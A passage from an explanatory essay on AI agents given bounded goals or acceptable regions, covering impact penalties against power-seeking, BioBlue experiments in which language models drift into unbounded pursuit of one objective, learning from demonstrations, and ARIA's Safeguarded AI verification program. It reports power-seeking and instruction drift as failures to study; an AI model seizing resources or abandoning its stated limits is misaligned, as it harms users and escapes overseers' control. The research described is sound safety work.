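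But the formula also counts disorder that other people cause. If a neighbor is equally likely to visit or not, that uncertainty adds $\log 2$, or about 0.7, to the potential, and the agent can remove it by locking the gate. An agent that minimized disordering potential would therefore have a reason to make people more predictable.

Another criterion is the distance from default behavior, usually measured by KL divergence. Suppose the default policy goes to the corner shop half the time and steals once in a thousand trips. Always going to the shop has a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.7, and always stealing has a divergence of $\log 1000$, or about 6.9. The agent therefore chooses the shop if both plans meet the target. As with quantilizers, both this criterion and random choice protect people only if the behavior the agent starts from is fairly harmless.

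The best experimental evidence comes from a related method that Turner developed for maximizers, called attainable utility preservation. It penalizes an agent for changing how well it could do on a range of other tasks. In its simplest form, the penalty for action $a$ is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|,$$

where $Q_i$ is the best expected total the agent could still achieve on task $i$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Suppose that after doing nothing, the agent could score 5 on each of three other tasks. After a trip to the shop it could score 5, 4.9 and 5.1, so the penalty is about 0.07. After taking over a warehouse it could score 50, 20 and 5, and the penalty is 20. Gaining power counts as a change, and so does breaking something the agent might need.

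Turner reports that this led to cautious behavior in small grid worlds and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The agents still performed well on their main tasks, and the penalty needed little extra computation. In the grid worlds, the penalty worked even when Turner generated the other tasks at random, without telling the agent anything about what people wanted. The results are encouraging, but the environments are far simpler than a city or a company. Turner says the thesis doesn't present a reliable way to stop AIs from seeking power.

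A region makes such criteria easier to use. A maximizer has to weigh the penalty against its reward, and a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. An agent whose goal is a region can choose the plan with the lowest penalty among those that meet the goal. However, always choosing the lowest penalty is another form of maximization, as the locked gate shows. The SatisfIA project aims to forbid agents from maximizing any function that evaluates the state or history of the world, though it might allow them to maximize the randomness of their own policy. Setting an acceptable level for each safety criterion too, then choosing at random among the remaining plans, would fit this rule better. SatisfIA still treats the general usefulness of these criteria as a working hypothesis.

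### Language models with bounded goals

Researchers have also begun to test what language models do with bounded goals. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) presents tests based on ideas from biology and economics, with observations in a simplified format. In some tasks, the model has to keep several quantities near target values, and too much of any of them is undesirable. In others, it has to balance several objectives that have no upper limit. The tasks run for many steps, so the model has time to drift from its instructions.

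The main finding, summarized in the follow-up post *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, is that models trained to follow instructions occasionally switch to pursuing one objective without limit, even in the tasks with target values. Models can therefore behave in extreme ways even when the stated goal gives them no reason to.

A switch that is rare at any one step can still matter in a long task. If, for illustration, a model had a one in a thousand chance of switching at each step, independent of earlier steps, it would switch at least once in 63 percent of 1,000-step runs. An upper limit in the instructions can't prevent this if the model stops following them.

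This failure differs from the ones Armstrong and Turner describe. Their agents follow the stated goal exactly and find drastic ways to achieve it, while these models depart from the goal. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about agents built to aim at a region. A language model that reads "keep this near 20" in its instructions has learned its behavior from text, human feedback and rewards, and nothing in its design forces it to compare each action with the target. SatisfIA's working hypotheses require programming the core decision rule directly instead of letting it emerge from training, which rules out using a single large neural network as the whole agent. The BioBlue results give some support to that choice, although an agent with a fixed decision rule would still need an accurate model of the world to know whether it was near the target.

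## Who draws the region, and what happens if it is drawn wrongly?

An agent can aim at its region perfectly and still do harm if the people who drew the region made a mistake. They may have left out a metric, set a limit at the wrong level or ignored someone the task affects. They may also have assumed the region is convex when it isn't.

### Left, right or the middle of the road

Suppose a new country has to choose which side of the road to drive on, and the only metric is the share of drivers who keep to the right. Shares of 0 and 1 are both acceptable, but anything in between causes collisions. The acceptable region consists of two separate points, so it isn't convex.

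The government could toss a coin and announce the result. Everyone would then drive on the same side, and the expected share would be 0.5. If the goal concerns expected totals and the user accepts this coin toss, the region must include 0.5. The same reasoning applies to any two acceptable outcomes and any odds, so a user who accepts every lottery between acceptable outcomes must have a convex region.

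But the expected share is also 0.5 if each driver tosses a coin separately every morning. A region that limits only the expected share can't allow the government's toss without also allowing the drivers' tosses. Convexity is a safe assumption when chance picks one acceptable result for everyone, but not when the average actually happens on the roads.

An extra metric can fix this. If $s$ is the share of drivers who keep to the right, two drivers who meet are on conflicting sides with probability $2s(1-s)$. This is 0 after the government's toss, whichever way the coin lands, and 0.5 when drivers toss their own coins. The user can ask for a share anywhere between 0 and 1 and a conflict probability of exactly 0. That region is convex, and it includes the government's toss but not the drivers' separate tosses. However, choosing this metric requires knowing why intermediate shares are bad.

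Without convexity, the planning algorithm of Dima and colleagues loses its guarantee. When an action can lead to several states, the algorithm gives each state a shifted copy of the region to aim for. The average of these copies has to stay inside the original region. For a convex region $\mathcal{E}$ it does, because $\tfrac12\mathcal{E}+\tfrac12\mathcal{E}=\mathcal{E}$. For the two-point region,

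$$\tfrac12\{0,1\}+\tfrac12\{0,1\}=\{0,\tfrac12,1\},$$

so the agent could aim for 0 in one state and 1 in the other, and miss the region in expectation. The proof that suitable action probabilities always exist relies on convexity in the same way. Blackwell's strategy has trouble too, since an average of 0.5 is equally far from both acceptable points and the strategy can't tell which way to steer.

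A designer can split a non-convex region into convex pieces and check them one at a time. This is easy for two pieces, but a task with twenty independent either-or choices has about a million pieces. The user can instead pick one acceptable point, such as everyone keeping right, because the planning algorithm also works for a region with a single point. The share of people who keep right can't exceed 1, so if the expected share is 1, everyone keeps right in every possible outcome.

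People sometimes prefer a lottery between two options to either option alone. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving policies, one comfortable and one fast. Of the people asked, 60 percent prefer the comfortable policy to the fast one, yet a majority prefers an even mixture to both. A convex region can represent this preference because it can contain the midpoint between two policies without containing either policy.

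### Bad apples

Like a reward, a region can allow harm if nobody lists the metric that would measure it, as happened with the stolen fruit and the deleted file. Someone still has to think of theft, but adding a metric for it is somewhat easier with a region, because the user only has to set a limit and doesn't have to decide how much fruit a theft is worth.

Even a listed metric may be slightly wrong. Suppose a household wants between 9 and 12 sound apples, but its agent counts apples without checking for rot. The corner shop sells a bag of 9 with 8 sound apples, the market sells 11 with 10 sound, and an orchard sells 14, all sound. A trader is giving away a crate of 60 with only 3 sound.

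| Goal for the number of apples counted | Purchases that meet it | Sound apples |
|---|---|---|
| As many as possible | Crate | 3 |
| At least 9 | All four | 3 to 14 |
| Between 9 and 12 | Corner shop or market | 8 or 10 |
| Between 10 and 12 | Market | 10 |

The maximizer picks the purchase with the largest error. A minimum permits the same purchase without requiring it. A band excludes the crate but may leave the household one apple short, and raising the lower limit by one apple corrects this. In general, if the measured value is never more than $e$ away from the true one, requiring a measured value between $l+e$ and $u-e$ guarantees a true value between $l$ and $u$. (Here the count is never too low, so only the lower limit has to move.)

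Margins for error narrow the band, though. If a room should be between 19 and 22 degrees and the thermometer can be off by 1.5 degrees either way, only a reading of 20.5 guarantees that the room is in range, and with a less accurate thermometer no reading does.

The margin also depends on the bound on the error. If the trader lets the agent take apples one at a time, eleven rotten ones meet the strictest goal in the table. The agent has no reason to prefer them to the market's apples, but its goal doesn't rule them out.

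Errors that still rank the options correctly harm an agent with a target more than a maximizer, as with the underestimated totals in Dumas's experiments. But a maximizer needs the ranking to be correct even at the extremes, and the crate of rotten apples is an extreme case where the ranking is wrong.

### Do you have to know the best to know what is good enough?

Stirling, Goodrich and Packard (2002), in *Satisficing Equilibria*, argue that the aspiration levels in Simon's satisficing are arbitrary. If a level is too low, the agent may needlessly do worse than it could have, and if it is too high, no option may qualify. They add that it is hard to choose a good, attainable level without first finding the best solution, which is the search satisficing was supposed to avoid.

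The objection is strongest when a sensible level depends on what is available. For example, a household that doesn't know the town's prices can't tell whether six euros is a generous budget for ten apples or an impossible one. The objection is much weaker when the level comes from a need, since a family that eats ten apples a week can ask for ten without knowing how many the town could supply.

Their alternative compares the benefits and costs of each option instead of comparing options with a fixed level. An option is good enough if its benefits at least equal its costs, and if no other option offers more benefit without costing more, or costs less without offering less benefit. Suppose four delivery routes have these values:

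| Route | Benefit | Cost | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 6 | No, A offers more for less |
| C | 14 | 12 | Yes |
| D | 3 | 5 | No, it costs more than it brings |

This avoids setting a level, but benefits and drawbacks now need a common unit, which users of regions hoped to avoid. Rejecting route B also requires knowing about route A, so the agent can't stop at the first good option it finds. Stirling and colleagues adapt a philosophical theory by Isaac Levi that multiplies one side of the comparison by a constant, the index of boldness, so someone may still have to choose a number.

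A user can also keep the region and tell the agent to get as close to it as possible when the region is out of reach. As with the heated room, the best policy then depends on the units. If the medicine truck should bring each village three crates, the closest it can get is two each on average. But if someone records the second village's deliveries in kilograms, at 20 kilograms per crate, a shortage there looks twenty times as large. The closest policy then brings the second village almost three crates on average and the first village only one.

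Another reply is to find out what is feasible and then adjust the level. Finding out is quick in a known environment but NP-hard against an opponent. The user then has to set the level well below the highest feasible one, or the region will again require the maximum.

A minimum set too low gives the agent more freedom than the user intended, but the planning algorithm may reduce that freedom. Dima and colleagues note that if the user sets only a minimum for a single metric, the target range initially extends up to the highest feasible total. When the algorithm shrinks the range to fit a particular action, the upper end can fall below the highest feasible total in later states. The agent then has an upper limit that the user didn't ask for. This can prevent needless extremes, but it gives the agent no information about whether the original minimum was high enough.

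### Learning acceptability from demonstrations

People often find it easier to demonstrate acceptable behavior than to specify a threshold for it. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) uses such demonstrations, assuming only that the behavior was good enough for the demonstrator, whose standards may change with experience or fatigue. Imitation learning usually makes the stronger assumption that the demonstrator's behavior is close to the best possible.

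Their method, MinSubFI, works without estimating those standards. It describes each attempt by several cost features, for which lower is better. For a simulated moon lander, these include the squared distance from the landing pad and the squared angle. If a new landing is at least as good as a demonstrated one on every feature, its weighted sum of costs is no higher for any nonnegative weights. The demonstrator accepted the demonstrated landing, so the new one must be acceptable too, whatever the weights and threshold were.

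To train the agent, they measure how far an attempt $\xi$ is from beating a demonstration $\tilde\xi$ on every feature by a margin:

$$\sum_k\max\bigl(0,\;\alpha_k\,(f_k(\xi)-f_k(\tilde\xi))+1\bigr).$$

Here $f_k$ is the value of feature $k$, and $\alpha_k$ sets the size of the margin. Suppose a demonstration has costs of 3 for distance and 4 for rotation, the agent's landing has 2 and 5, and both $\alpha_k$ are 1. Distance contributes 0 and rotation contributes 2, so the agent has to rotate less. Once the agent beats a demonstration by the margin on a feature, that demonstration stops influencing training on that feature, so poor demonstrations drop out early.

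The number of demonstrations that still influence training also bounds how often the agent's behavior will be unacceptable for new ones. If 30 out of 100 demonstrations still influence training, the behavior will be acceptable for at least 70 percent of new demonstrations on average. The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy and that the achievable feature values form a convex set, which may not hold for a neural network.

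Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated control tasks, with 100 demonstrations from a mediocre trained policy for each. They measured how often an agent's behavior was guaranteed to be acceptable, relative to how often one demonstration would be acceptable by the standard of another. A value above 1 means that the agent did better than a randomly chosen demonstration. Behavioral cloning copies the demonstrator's actions, T-REX learns a reward from ranked demonstrations and maximizes it, and GAIL trains an agent until a second network can't distinguish it from the demonstrator:

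| Task | Cloning | T-REX | GAIL | MinSubFI (online version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.19 | 0.04 | 2.24 | 2.64 |
| Landing on the moon | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.03 |
| One-legged hopper | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.40 | 1.63 |
| Running "cheetah" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.99 | 1.93 |
| Two-legged walker | 8.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.44 |

MinSubFI is the only method in the table that stays above 1 on every task, although other methods beat it on three. The comparison favors it somewhat because it trains on the same features that define acceptability here.

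The pole-balancing result shows how a reward can leave out a metric. T-REX scored 199 on the task's true reward, almost the same as MinSubFI's 198, but its cart moved sideways far more than any demonstrator's usually did. High acceptability doesn't guarantee a high true reward either. On the hopper task, GAIL had the highest acceptability but a true reward of 601, compared with 858 for the demonstrations. MinSubFI reached 1,470, and a version of T-REX that used the same cost features reached 2,657.

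The only test with human demonstrations used the moon lander, which non-experts steered with a game controller. Their average reward was 173, compared with 193 for the online version of MinSubFI and −75 for the best competing method. But the other four versions of MinSubFI scored between −487 and 6, so the result depends heavily on the version. The worst human attempt scored −419, and its pilot would probably not have called it acceptable.

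Demonstrations show points inside the acceptable region, but not where its boundary lies. A novice who lands one meter from the pad might have accepted five meters. MinSubFI therefore requires at least the demonstrated quality on every feature, which is safe but stricter than necessary. If the demonstrator cared about fuel but the features don't include it, the guarantee doesn't cover fuel.

People can also teach a system how important each metric is to them. In one version of Xiong and Singh's method, people see two answers from a language model and name the metric on which the answers differ most. The algorithm can estimate the weight of each metric from these replies because people should name a metric more often when it has a higher weight. If two answers differ by 5 points on both harmlessness and helpfulness, then by their formula, someone who gives harmlessness a weight of 0.7 and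 helpfulness a weight of 0.3 should name harmlessness 88 percent of the time. The required level still has to come from people or from trial and error.

### When people want different regions

One system often has to serve several groups. Xiong and Singh give each group its own region and offer two ways to combine them. In one, which they call consensus, the system aims for the intersection of the regions, the results that every group accepts. In their setting the regions always intersect, because each one sets only minimum rewards, so high enough rewards on every metric satisfy every group. The system may still be unable to achieve those rewards, in which case it gets as close to the intersection as it can.

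Regions with upper limits may not overlap at all. If one group wants a shared office between 18 and 20 degrees and another wants it between 21 and 23, no temperature suits both. Xiong and Singh's other method still works, because it only needs the distance $d_n$ from each group's region. It minimizes

$$\left(\sum_n\zeta_n\,d_n^{2q}\right)^{1/q},$$

where $\zeta_n$ is the weight of group $n$ and $q$ is at least 1. A larger $q$ gives more attention to whichever group is worst off. If the group that prefers a cooler office has a weight of 0.8 and the other has 0.2, the results are:

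| Quantity to minimize | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of plain distances | 20.0 |
| The formula with $q=1$ | 20.2 |
| The formula with $q=2$ | 20.4 |
| The formula as $q$ grows without limit | 20.5 |

Adding up plain distances gives the larger group everything it wants, while squaring them first leads to a compromise that neither group accepts. Fairness toward the worst-off group also slows learning. The proven error bound falls to a tenth of its value after 100 times as many rounds with $q=1$, but only after 10,000 times as many with $q=2$.

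A compromise between convex regions can be worse than either side's choice. If half the country wants everyone to drive on the left and the other half wants everyone to drive on the right, the formula gives an expected share of 0.5, which again allows each driver to pick a side by tossing a coin. If both groups also ask for a conflict probability of zero, the closest result is a single coin toss for the whole country. In the office, the groups could take turns, with 19 degrees one day and 22 the next. This averages 20.5, so the formula can't distinguish it from a constant 20.5, which never suits anyone.

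A capable system may make some of these conflicts easier to solve. *Value-Aligned Imitation via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the MinSubFI work, suggests that when people's standards are far below what a system can do, one policy may satisfy people with different objectives. This helps when the groups' regions overlap but are hard to reach. It doesn't help with the office, where the regions don't overlap, unless the system can heat two rooms separately.

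Someone also has to choose how much weight each group gets. Xiong and Singh learn what each group cares about from its feedback, but they take the weights as given. Choosing the weights is a political decision that feedback about individual preferences cannot settle.

### Specifications that an AI has to prove it meets

The same questions arise for the safety specifications in "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. Dima and colleagues compare their regions to these specifications. Under the proposal, an AI can carry out a plan only after a verifier proves that the plan meets the specification according to a mathematical model of the world. The specification might, for example, limit how much a plan may raise the probability of a blackout compared with doing nothing.

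*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers the objection that nobody can write good enough specifications. It argues that a specification only has to define which states a system may enter in a particular setting, not everything people value. Sometimes it is enough to prove that a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety. People can also inspect the specification and use narrow AI systems to look for cases it fails to cover.

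One commenter, who attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, calls it "vaporware" and thinks it suits only well-understood, closed domains. Another asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. This is the problem of omitted metrics again, because the ways of manipulating a person are harder to list than the forbidden states of a power plant.

The main test of the approach is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program of the British research agency ARIA. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that the program had dropped its plan to train specialized AI systems because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the needed abilities anyway. The program would instead build a broader set of verification tools, and its leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

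In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann, who now directs the program, writes that timely international agreement on requiring such checks for powerful AI has become less likely. The program has moved toward making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active work on specification languages and open funding for cybersecurity.

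Dalrymple argues that an AI will find a proof checker harder to exploit than ordinary tests, because a proof must cover every case. But a proof only shows that a system meets the specification as written. Ammann therefore expects people to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions as AI produces more of the proofs. Her plan also includes research on how affected groups can deliberate about acceptable risks, and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences when some are unknown.
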